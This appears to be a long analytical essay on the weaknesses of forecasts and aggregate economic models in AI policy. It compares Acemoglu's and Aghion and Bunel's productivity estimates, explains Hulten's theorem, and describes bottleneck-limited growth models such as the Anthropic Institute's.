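# The shortcomings of forecasts and aggregate economic models in AI policy

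## Forecasts and aggregate models in AI policy

Governments, central banks and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to prepare for systems that do a growing share of human work. Most of their decisions depend on quantities nobody has observed yet. A finance ministry wants to know how fast the economy will grow and how much tax it will collect, since AI may move income from wages to profits and many countries tax the two differently. A labour ministry needs to know how many jobs will be lost, in which occupations and how soon, because a retraining programme takes years to build. All of them also want to know what a policy such as a wage subsidy would change.

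Most of the answers come from two tools, forecasts and aggregate models. A forecast is a statement about what will happen and by when, sometimes with a probability. It may come from a survey of experts, a betting market or a trend line. An aggregate model is a set of equations linking a few totals that represent a whole economy, such as output, capital and labour. Many forecasts come from aggregate models, so people tend to treat the two as the same thing. But a model can also be used to work out what would happen if somebody acted differently, which is closer to what a minister needs.

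Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of artificial general intelligence for the American research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They define artificial general intelligence as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They observe that decision-makers have tended not to use forecasts, partly because a 20 percent chance of some event gives an official little idea whether a given course of action would change that probability. They would prefer forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the timing would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Answering those questions requires a model of some kind, even if it exists only in the forecaster's head.

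### The parts of an aggregate model

Output is the value of what an economy produces in a year, less the materials used up on the way: for a bakery, the bread sold minus the flour bought. Suppose the bakery has two bakers and one oven and turns out 200 loaves a day. If it doubles its staff and ovens and sells 400, it has simply used more of everything. If somebody rearranges the shifts and the same two bakers get 220 loaves from the same oven, then total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, has gone up by 10 percent. A common way to write this for a whole economy is

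Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, A is TFP, and α is a number between 0 and 1 for how much capital matters relative to labour. Nobody measures A directly. Economists work it out as whatever remains of output growth once they have accounted for K and L. The simplest way to put AI into the equation is to raise A, and then nearly everything depends on by how much.

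Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that it matches past data or published estimates. If owners of capital have received about a third of national income for decades, the modeller sets α to one third. That value may no longer hold if conditions change, just as a driver who plans a trip using the car's past fuel consumption will underestimate the fuel needed if the car is now towing a caravan.

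A market is in equilibrium when prices have adjusted until buyers want to buy exactly what sellers want to sell. A stallholder who halves the price of strawberries at closing time is moving the market towards equilibrium. In a simple equilibrium model of the labour market, the wage moves until everyone who wants a job at that wage has one. If an AI system replaces clerks, the result in the model is therefore lower pay for clerks, or clerks moving to other jobs. The model can produce unemployed clerks only if the modeller adds something that keeps them out of work.

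The last piece is the representative agent. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) describes how macroeconomic models often treat the choices of all the different people in a sector, such as consumers, as the choices of one standard individual who maximises utility (how well off people are by their own judgement). Suppose one household lives on wages of $50,000 and another on dividends of $150,000. The representative household has the average, $100,000. If AI moves $20,000 from wages to dividends, the average is still $100,000, so the model shows no change.

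Kirman thought the problem went deeper than hidden inequality. He considered it unjustified to model many people as a single individual even when each of them maximises utility, and called the conclusions drawn this way "usually misleading and often wrong". An, Chang and Kim (2009) tested a version of this claim. They built an artificial economy in which all prices were flexible and all markets cleared, but households could not fully insure themselves by borrowing and saving, and could not choose their hours freely. They then tried to explain the economy's totals as the decisions of a single stand-in household. The household that fitted was likely to have strange or unstable preferences, although the preferences of the simulated households had not changed.

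The Crooked Timber blog post *A snippet on representative agents* argues that adding a manageable amount of variety to the standard macroeconomic models is unlikely to change their predictions about the whole economy very much. If so, the representative agent is not a strong reason to distrust those models, and their critics have to look for other faults as well. This partial defence may well be right for totals such as output, but it is less reassuring about work, because An and colleagues found that the representative agent fails in the labour market.

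### Predict, then act

Predict-then-act means forecasting the future and then choosing the best policy for that forecast. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, divides it into three questions, asked in order: what will future conditions be, what is the best near-term decision, and how sensitive is that decision to the conditions?

A labour ministry following this order might start from a forecast that AI will displace, say, 5 percent of office workers within ten years. It would then work out which retraining budget gives the most benefit for its cost at 5 percent, repeat the calculation at 4 and 6 percent, find that the best budget barely changes, and stop. It would not have examined what happens if the true figure turns out to be 30 percent.

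This approach is sensible for many decisions. Lempert and Miro say in *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)* that such methods work well when uncertainties are small, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) add in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that the predictions must also be uncontroversial. When predictions are inaccurate and disputed, the parties tend either to argue about the projection and never get to the policy, or to settle on a policy that fails when the future turns out differently.

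Lempert and colleagues give the example of terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law under which the federal government would compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money rather than save it. They had to assume how much a future Congress would compensate uninsured owners after a large attack, and they assumed it would pay nothing. Many people at the time thought this unrealistic, and according to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other level of compensation would have turned the estimated cost into a saving. Lempert and colleagues developed a rival method and are hardly neutral, but this point does not depend on their method.

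Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel's *Deep Uncertainty* divides uncertainty into five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, which can help judge when there is too much uncertainty for predict-then-act. The table adds an AI example for each level.

| Level | What the analyst knows | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A clear enough future | Roughly what will happen, with doubts too small to bother measuring | Next month's electricity use at a data centre that already runs at a steady load |
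| 2. Alternate futures with probabilities | The possible futures and how probable each is | The error rate of a translation system on documents like the thousands already tested |
| 3. Alternate futures with ranking | Which futures are likelier, but not by how much | Whether call centres or hospitals will automate more of their work in the next two years |
| 4. Multiplicity of futures | A set of plausible futures in no agreed order | The share of today's jobs that AI will do in twenty years |
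| 5. Unknown future | Only that one does not know | An effect of AI that nobody has thought of |

Analysts handle the first level by varying a model's inputs slightly, the second with a forecast and a confidence interval, and the third with a few scenarios ranked by likelihood. The fourth and fifth levels make up deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists the same three conditions, joined by "and/or", so any one of them is enough to make uncertainty deep.

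The timing of advanced AI seems to meet at least the first two criteria. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about it. They also cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians for the same two questions were 13 and 48 years later, at 2060 and 2164.

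People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief reasonably object that one can always write some down, and that refusing to do so only hides the ones implied by the eventual choice. That may satisfy a single decision-maker, but a ministry's advisers hold different beliefs, and it has little basis for choosing between them. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, that is, whether events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time.

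### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model that fits the past very well can still be misleading about policy. The models he discussed predict next year's economy from this year's state, the government's policy, random shocks, and fixed numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put it into the equations and leave the fixed numbers unchanged. But those numbers summarise how people behave, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so changing the policy changes the numbers too.

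Lucas's best-known target was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large models then in use implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued that producers raise output when they mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. Once higher inflation is normal, they stop making the mistake and the extra output disappears. The old data alone would therefore have shown a stable trade-off until the government tried to use it.

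The error can be large, as Lucas's example of a tax credit for buying machinery shows. At the rates he used, a machine loses 15 percent of its value each year and a firm's cost of capital is 14 percent. Having a $100 machine for a year therefore costs $29, which is the $100 price plus $14 in interest, minus the $85 the machine is still worth. If firms get a 10 percent credit and believe it is permanent, they pay $90, but the machine's value next year is also 10 percent lower, so the yearly cost falls by only $2.90, to $26.10.

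Suppose instead that firms know the credit lasts one year and is then absent for five on average. A machine bought for $90 will be worth the full $85 next year, when the credit is gone, so the yearly cost is $17.60. In a year without the credit, the cost is $30.70, slightly above $29, because there is a one in five chance that the credit returns and lowers the value of machines firms already own. Switching the credit on now saves $13.10, about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would, and in Lucas's model investment responds in proportion. The leading study of such credits had treated them as permanent. Lucas thought realistic delays would lower the ratio somewhat, but still expected the true effect to be several times the published estimate.

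He said that the forecasters' short-term record was good and likely to improve, but that it was not evidence that their models could evaluate policies. He expected economists to be able to assess stable, well-understood rules, but not one-off measures, because nobody can say how firms will interpret a policy they have never seen before. Much of AI policy consists of such measures.

Lucas says little about technology, though he supposes in a footnote that random drift describes technological change well enough. Applying his critique to AI is therefore an extension, but a natural one. Students choose courses and firms choose machines according to what they expect AI to do, and an α estimated when machines could not do office work may not hold once they can. The usual response to the critique also helps less with AI. After 1976 many economists rebuilt their models on people's tastes and the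 available technology, arguing that these would stay the same when policy changed, but AI changes the technology.

### Reddel's complaints, and the case for simple models

In 2023, Max Reddel, who works on AI governance, brought several of these worries together. He argued that earlier modelling of AI governance had mostly relied on game theory and neoclassical macroeconomic models, and that both were ill suited to a system in which companies, governments and the public keep reacting to one another and to the technology. He proposed replacing them with simulations of many interacting actors, run across thousands of scenarios. His argument contains four complaints that are worth separating, because one may apply to a model when the others don't.

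He first objects that traditional models assume idealised rational actors, who weigh costs and benefits correctly and in some cases foresee the future, whereas a fast advance in AI might cause surprise and panic. A case supports this objection if the prediction failed because people did something a rational actor would not have done.

Aggregate models can hide who gains and who loses, and they can also omit interactions that change the totals themselves. A model with the first problem can still forecast output accurately, so each case has to be examined for both.

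Reddel also says modellers often ignore uncertainty by reducing a range of possible values to a single number, or by varying it slightly and averaging the results. This complaint is the easiest to test. An estimate fails if varying the uncertain number across its plausible range changes the recommended policy, and the terrorism insurance estimate fails badly.

Finally, he objects to using a single measure of value, typically total consumption over time, with later years counting for less. Safety, equality and freedom then count only to the extent that someone has converted them into the same unit. This objection matters when different weights would change the ranking of policies. But when people's values conflict, some will lose out however the analyst presents the results, and a weighted sum at least makes the weights explicit.

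Reddel's argument is general and does not show that a particular AI forecast went wrong for these reasons. The faults can also occur separately. An economist can run a model with one representative household through ten thousand scenarios, which addresses uncertainty but still ignores differences between households. A simulation with a million varied households includes those differences, but running it once with a single guess for each parameter ignores uncertainty.

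Economists' standard defense of simple models is a good one. A model with three equations fits on a page, where a reader can see what it assumes. It also forces its author to be consistent. A briefing paper can predict on one page that AI will double company profits and on the next that unemployment will halve consumer spending, but anyone who puts both predictions into a model has to specify who is buying the goods. Reddel concedes this point, since he thinks writing a model down exposes contradictions in what people believe. A simple model also produces numbers that people can later compare with events, though for long-range predictions about AI this may take a long time.

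Because the published estimate of the tax credit's effect came from an explicit model, Lucas could show that it was several times too low. He found the assumption that firms regarded the credit as permanent, replaced it, and calculated the difference. He had little patience with critics who called models too big, too messy or too simplistic without saying what followed from those flaws.

The cases below concern AI or earlier large changes. Each was chosen because its forecast or model is documented in enough detail for a reader to find the assumption the result depends on and, where enough years have passed, to compare the prediction with what happened.

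## The formula behind low and high estimates of AI's productivity gain

In 2024 economists published two estimates of how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) over the following ten years, both based on the same formula. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel Prize in economics that year, put the gain at no more than 0.66 percent in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which circulated as a draft from April 2024. Aghion and Bunel (2024) put it at 6.8 percent in *AI and Growth*.

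The gap between the low and high estimates is large enough to matter to a finance ministry. Aghion and Bunel put France's potential productivity growth at 0.5 percent a year. They estimate that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year, more than doubling that rate, while Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year, which a statistical office would struggle to detect.

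### Hulten's theorem

The formula rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which shows how to add up improvements in separate parts of an economy. For each task, take the percentage by which its cost falls and multiply it by the task's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the official measure of output. The sum is the rise in TFP:

g ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Here g is the percentage rise in TFP, s₁ is the first task's share of GDP, c₁ is the percentage fall in its cost, and so on through all n tasks. If checking contracts accounts for 2 percent of GDP and new software makes it 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent. (Hulten worked with industries, and his weight was an industry's sales divided by GDP.)

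The formula doesn't require knowing who uses the contracts or where the lawyers go next, because in a competitive economy that already uses its workers well, an hour of work is worth roughly the same wherever the worker does it. An hour that the software frees is therefore worth about what it used to cost. This reasoning requires markets that work well and improvements that are small, since a large improvement changes the shares themselves.

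Acemoglu attaches a condition when he applies the theorem to AI. In the abstract of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the macroeconomic result holds "so long as" AI's effects come from cost savings or productivity improvements at the level of tasks. He then replaces the long sum with averages:

TFP gain = GDP share of exposed tasks × share profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour share

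A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up substantially. Multiplying exposure by profitability gives the part of the economy that AI will affect. The formula also includes the labour share because the studies behind the cost saving measured only workers' time, and a firm that saves 27 percent of its wage bill does not save on other costs, such as rent.

### Four disagreements and a factor of ten

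In Acemoglu's estimate, tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of GDP and using AI is profitable in 23 percent of those, so AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy. In the affected tasks, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5 percent of total costs, so total costs fall by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent. Acemoglu used the same two intermediate figures, 4.6 and about 14 percent, when he explained his estimate in Fortune (2024).

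In Aghion and Bunel's calculation, AI affects 30 percent of the economy (60 percent × 50 percent) and cuts costs there by 22.8 percent (40 percent × 57 percent). Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 6.8 percent.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side, lets visitors enter their own, and adds a third set from Anton Korinek and co-authors. The inputs and ratios in the table come from there. The last two columns show how Acemoglu's 0.66 percent changes if one input changes alone, and if the changes accumulate from the top row down.

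| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain, only this input changed | Ten-year gain, changes accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% | 6.8% |

Each of the four changes raises the estimate, and together they multiply it by about ten, but no single change takes it above 2 percent. Exposure and profitability together account for a factor of 6.5. The labour share has little effect, and the difference in its value may only reflect which draft of Acemoglu's paper Aghion and Bunel had read. They attribute their 57 percent to Acemoglu, and using it reproduces the 0.71 percent in his April 2024 draft.

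Aghion and Bunel also give a range for each input except the labour share. The gain over ten years is 0.65 percent with every input at its lowest and 12.4 percent with every input at its highest, nineteen times as much. They call 0.68 percentage points a year their median, but they calculated it by multiplying the values they found most reasonable, and they attach no probabilities to the range. Max Reddel's criticism of reducing a range to a single number applies to both papers' headline figures, though Aghion and Bunel do report the range.

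### Where the inputs came from

The 20 percent for exposure is rounded from 19.9 percent and is based on 2023 work by Eloundou and colleagues. People and OpenAI's model GPT-4 read descriptions of the tasks in American jobs and judged whether a language model, or software using one, could cut the time a task takes by at least half. Nobody had an AI system do the tasks, so the ratings are opinions from early 2023 about what models could do at the time.

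Aghion and Bunel cite a similar exercise that produced 18.5 percent for advanced countries. Their own 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who started from the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks people do. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the 60 percent is not a share of GDP but assume the GDP share would be similar.

This tripling of exposure is the largest step in the table, and the higher figure seems to measure something broader. Many jobs require reading and reasoning, so a measure based on abilities will include a lot of work that AI helps with only a little. Yet Aghion and Bunel multiply the 60 percent by a 40 percent saving that researchers measured on writing, coding and customer chats, the kind of work the narrower definition already covers. Suppose the saving is 40 percent on the original 20 percent of GDP and only 10 percent on the rest of the 60 percent.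 The average saving is then 20 percent, and their estimate falls by half, to 3.4 percent.

To estimate profitability, Acemoglu used a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who compared the cost of installing a vision system with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, American firms would have gained from installing one for 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could perform. The study did not cover language models, on which the exposure ratings depend.

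Aghion and Bunel object that keeping the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective at 23 percent for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues had calculated how the share would grow if costs fell. At 22 percent a year, which is one estimate of the recent decline in the cost of computing, costs would end the decade at about 8 percent of their starting level, and AI would be cost-effective in roughly half of the tasks. At 50 percent a year, it would be cost-effective in about 80 percent. Cheaper computing does not make it equally cheaper to fit a system into a hospital's records or retrain its staff, so half may be too high, but there is little reason to expect the share to stay at 23 percent.

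The cost saving of 27 percent is the midpoint between two results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found a gain of 14 percent among customer-service agents whose firm gave them an assistant running on a GPT-3-generation language model. Noy and Zhang (2023) found a gain of 40 percent among professionals given the first public version of ChatGPT for short writing tasks.

Aghion and Bunel interpret the same call-centre study differently, treating 14 percent as the gain in the first month and using the roughly 25 percent at which it settled after about three months. They also include an experiment by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which programmers using GitHub's Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, were 55.8 percent more productive on one exercise. Acemoglu had excluded it because the exercise was so narrow. The average of 25, 40 and 55.8 percent is about 40 percent. None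 of the three studies tested GPT-4 or anything later, so both estimates use the performance of systems from 2023 or earlier to forecast gains into the 2030s.

### What newer studies imply

The 27 percent figure has held up well for its age. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which gains were usually 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) points out that most of those results also come from early chatbots and autocomplete tools. That study covers three generations of coding tools used between 2022 and 2026.

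They combined public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what each produced afterwards. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of code changes, by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with agents that edit code alongside the developer, and 180 percent with agents that work alone. The number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, the versions that developers publish, by 30 percent.

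If developers' hours stayed the same, a 180 percent rise in commits means that each commit takes 64 percent less labour, and a 30 percent rise in releases means that each release takes 23 percent less. The saving from the newest tools is therefore far above Acemoglu's 27 percent for commits and slightly below it for releases. Both figures can be right if an analyst pairs each with the share of GDP it applies to. If writing code made up a third of the cost of producing software, a 64 percent saving on it would lower the total cost by 21 percent, close to the 23 percent saving per release. An analyst who applied the 64 percent to the whole software industry would then overestimate the gain about threefold.

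Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to later stages that still need human work, such as reviewing code and managing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At a value that low, extra code makes up for very little missing review, and even unlimited code would raise output by only a finite amount. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

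*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team accepts) per engineer within twelve months. A developer's output rose about 12 percent when they began using AI and then kept growing with use. With strict controls for the calendar month, the gain reached 50 percent. The company approached its target in the tenth month.

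A 50 percent rise in output corresponds to a labour saving of a third, again not far from 27 percent. He and colleagues regard this company as closer to an upper bound than to an average, because it placed no limits on AI use and the gain was barely present in its older code. The number of requests per reviewer also doubled, and people increasingly approved code without comment, but the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The steady growth after adoption is a problem for the studies behind both estimates, because a short trial would have measured the 12 percent gain and missed most of the later growth.

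Entering a newer result into the formula can introduce other errors. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps the 19.9 percent for exposure and 57 percent for the labour share, but replaces the 27 percent cost saving with 175.1 percent, the projected increase in worker productivity as models grow. Multiplying the three gives a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. But 175.1 percent cannot be a cost saving, because a cost cannot fall by more than 100 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour costs 64 percent less per unit, and using that figure lowers the result to 7.2 percent. The calculation also leaves out the profitable share. Including Acemoglu's estimate of 23 percent would lower the result further, to 1.7 percent.

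All this evidence concerns the cost saving, on which the two original papers differ by a factor of only 1.5. Much less evidence has appeared on exposure and profitability, which account for most of the gap between their estimates.

### Acemoglu's reasons for low inputs, and the replies

Acemoglu thinks the early studies overstate the saving from AI because they cover easy tasks. He calls a task easy if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, as transcribing a recording does. In a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough, the right action depends on context and there may be no objective record of success for a model to learn from. He therefore assumed a smaller saving for hard tasks. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), this lowered the estimate in the April 2024 draft from 0.71 to about 0.55 percent.

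He still expects slow change. In an essay published in July 2026, which Huxiu ran in Chinese as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he predicts that within ten years AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work. The 4.6 percent figure from 2024 also counted tasks in which AI only helps, so the two are not directly comparable. As a warning, he cites the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95 percent accurate in 1997 but brought consumers almost no gains over the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

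He also points to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel use the same history to argue the opposite. Factories gained little from electricity for about thirty years, until small motors allowed them to rearrange their machines. Aghion and Bunel count AI's thirty years from the 1990s, when programs that learn from data began to displace programs that follow written rules, so by their count the period is nearly over. The analogy can't settle the disagreement, because each side picks its own starting date.

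Aghion and Bunel's second calculation compares AI with earlier technologies instead of counting tasks. American labour productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007, when firms were adopting computers and the internet. If AI resembles that wave, it adds 0.8 points a year, and if it resembles electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3. These figures include the effect of giving each worker more equipment, which TFP excludes, so they support the 0.68 estimate only loosely. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, works from trends in investment in software, data and research. An abstract of his talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, puts the gain at up to 1 point a year for American labour productivity and about 0.3 for Europe.

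Some replies question Acemoglu's estimate rather than offer a full alternative. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), said that he would find 0.71 percentage points plausible, but not 0.71 percent spread over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes a more specific objection to Korinek, that tasks lie on a continuum of difficulty and AI can do harder ones as models improve. The article also proposes using wages to test Acemoglu's division of tasks into easy and hard. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up, the division is about right. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is reaching the hard tasks too.

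Acemoglu has since told the *Washington Post*, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that AI accelerated at the end of 2025 and the beginning of 2026, with agentic models, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, much better at coding and other simple cognitive work. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that agentic AI had arrived sooner than he expected when he wrote his paper, but maintained that firms were slow to use it in production. If he is right, the 2023 exposure rating is out of date, and the main dispute becomes the share of tasks where firms profit from AI.

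### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, is organised around four ways in which Acemoglu thinks AI can raise productivity: taking over tasks, helping people with tasks they keep, improving machines at tasks they already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate covers the first two, although he considers new tasks very important. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he linked much of America's post-war wage growth to new tasks and said that 40 to 50 percent of the work people do there now is related to them. An economist who applied the formula to computers in 1950 would have counted the savings on bookkeeping and typing but left out software development. However, new tasks accumulate over decades, so over ten years the omission is smaller than those percentages suggest.

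The formula omits new products for a similar reason. It measures savings on things people already pay for. A drug for a previously untreatable disease, for example, has no earlier cost to reduce.

Faster research could matter most of all, but Aghion and Bunel exclude it too, and say their estimate may be a lower bound for that reason. Cheaper production raises output once, and growth returns to its old rate when every firm has adopted AI. If AI speeds up the discovery of ideas, growth could stay higher. They compare AI to calculus, which let people work out the motion of planets and projectiles. They also see limits, because a model can propose millions of new materials but somebody still has to test them in a laboratory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a related argument by the economist Charles Jones that hard-to-improve steps in research hold back the rest.

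Harmful uses would have the opposite effect. Acemoglu warns that some of the new tasks may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Such work earns companies money and adds to GDP, so a finance ministry might collect more tax while people were worse off. Aghion and Bunel worry instead that a few large firms control the data and computing power and may keep out competitors who would spread the gains.

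The formula can, however, account for improvement in AI during the decade. An analyst could enter a larger saving, a lower cost and a longer list of exposed tasks for each successive year, but Acemoglu used one value of each for the whole period. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent and that the tools of 2026 brought the total increase to 30 percent.

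### The formula or the inputs?

The tenfold gap between the two papers' estimates comes entirely from their inputs, and neither set is convincing. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent looks too low to serve as an upper limit, since raising the profitable share alone to 50 percent more than doubles it to 1.4 percent. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent probably combines a broad measure of exposure with savings from a narrow set of tasks, and a modest correction lowers it to about 3.4 percent. For AI as it was in 2023, a fair estimate from the formula seems to lie between these corrected figures. Agentic systems raise that estimate by an amount nobody has measured, but the weak link between the amount of code written and the number of software releases is a reason not to raise it in proportion to the most impressive results.

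The formula makes this argument possible because economists can check and change its inputs. Aghion and Bunel could find the 23 percent, see that it assumed constant costs, and replace it, much as Lucas did with the tax credit. The formula is a reasonable tool for questions such as estimating the savings from cheaper office work over the next few years.

The formula is a poor tool for deciding whether AI will transform the economy, even with better inputs. If AI could do every task profitably without labour, the first three inputs would each be 100 percent, and with Acemoglu's labour share the formula would give a one-time gain of 53.5 percent. That figure would not include the effects of firms being able to build more AI workers, or of those workers doing research.

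## Growth models that allow AI to transform the economy

Hulten's theorem, the basis of the productivity formula, holds only for small improvements. A growth model can also handle large ones, and can account for the extra machines that firms would build and a possible speed-up in research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, presents a detailed model of this kind for the United States. It estimates that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than without AI, depending on the assumptions about the technology. Other models allow growth of 30 percent a year or more. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much the work that AI cannot do limits the rest of the economy, and whether AI speeds up its own improvement.

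### Bottlenecks and the elasticity of substitution

Imagine an economy that makes only houses, using two tasks, design and building. If y₁ is the amount of design work and y₂ the amount of building work, then

output = 1 / (0.5/y₁ + 0.5/y₂)

In an economy with two tasks, design and building, both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes designers ten times as productive and building stays the same, output rises to 1.82. Hulten's theorem, which counts design as half of GDP, would give 3.16, the square root of 10. Even an unlimited supply of designs would only raise output to 2, because the designs still have to be built.

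The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. In this equation it is 0.5. When design becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to building, firms use only half a percent more of it, so its share of spending shrinks. After the tenfold gain, design's share of GDP is 9 percent instead of 50. Hulten's estimate is too high because it keeps design's share fixed at 50 percent.

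People can also change jobs, which raises the ceiling. If design no longer needs anyone and every designer becomes a builder, building work doubles and output can reach 4. At an elasticity of 1, there is no ceiling. Output is then the square root of y₁ × y₂, design keeps half of all spending however far its price falls, and the tenfold gain multiplies output by the full 3.16. At elasticities above 1, extra designs partly replace building work, and the gain is larger than Hulten's theorem implies.

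In 2019, the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed that, in general, the error in Hulten's estimate depends on how much a task's share of GDP changes as the task becomes more productive. In the housing economy, the first 1 percent gain in design lowers its share by a quarter of a percentage point. Correcting for that brings the estimate for the tenfold gain down from 3.16 to 1.63, much closer to the true 1.82. If design instead became ten times less productive, output would fall to 0.18, lower than the 0.32 that Hulten's theorem gives. When tasks are hard to substitute, large improvements help less than their share of GDP suggests and large losses hurt more. Baqaee and Farhi used this to explain the damage from the oil crises of the 1970s.

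Bottlenecks also cause fast growth to slow. If design productivity doubles every year and building productivity never improves, output grows by 33 percent in the first year, then by 20, 11, 6 and 3 percent in the next four. An economist quoted in *On not feeling the AGI* makes this point about forecasts of explosive growth, saying that if productivity doubles every year in one product and doesn't change in another, overall productivity growth eventually falls to zero.

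Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic Institute model, is also the best-known proponent of this argument, which he calls "weak links". He and Christopher Tonetti extrapolated the pace at which machines took over tasks in the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) reports that they found output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey thinks weak links account for most of the gap between economists and AI researchers. Jones does not treat weak links as permanent. In a 2026 journal article that Huxiu published in Chinese, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year, compared with a historical 2 percent per person, if AI eventually automates nearly all of them.

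The size of the elasticity matters a great deal over decades, but there is little evidence on it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so economists have not established that a ceiling exists.

### How the Anthropic Institute model works

Korinek and colleagues divide the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. AI helps a person in some instances, does the work alone in others, and isn't used in the rest. The elasticity of 0.5 applies both between tasks and between instances of the same task. Applying it within a task is odd, because it implies that a contract reviewed by AI is a poor substitute for one reviewed by a lawyer. A firm that trusted the AI would presumably send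 it every contract, but the model can't produce such a sudden switch because Korinek and colleagues set the pace of adoption by assumption.

In the model, AI affects only workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62 percent of all workers. Everyone else, including electricians and care workers, is unaffected.

Automated work requires capital, mainly computers. In the model, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the rent its owners can charge. Owners therefore keep part of the productivity gain, all of which would go to wages if capital were unlimited at an unchanged rent.

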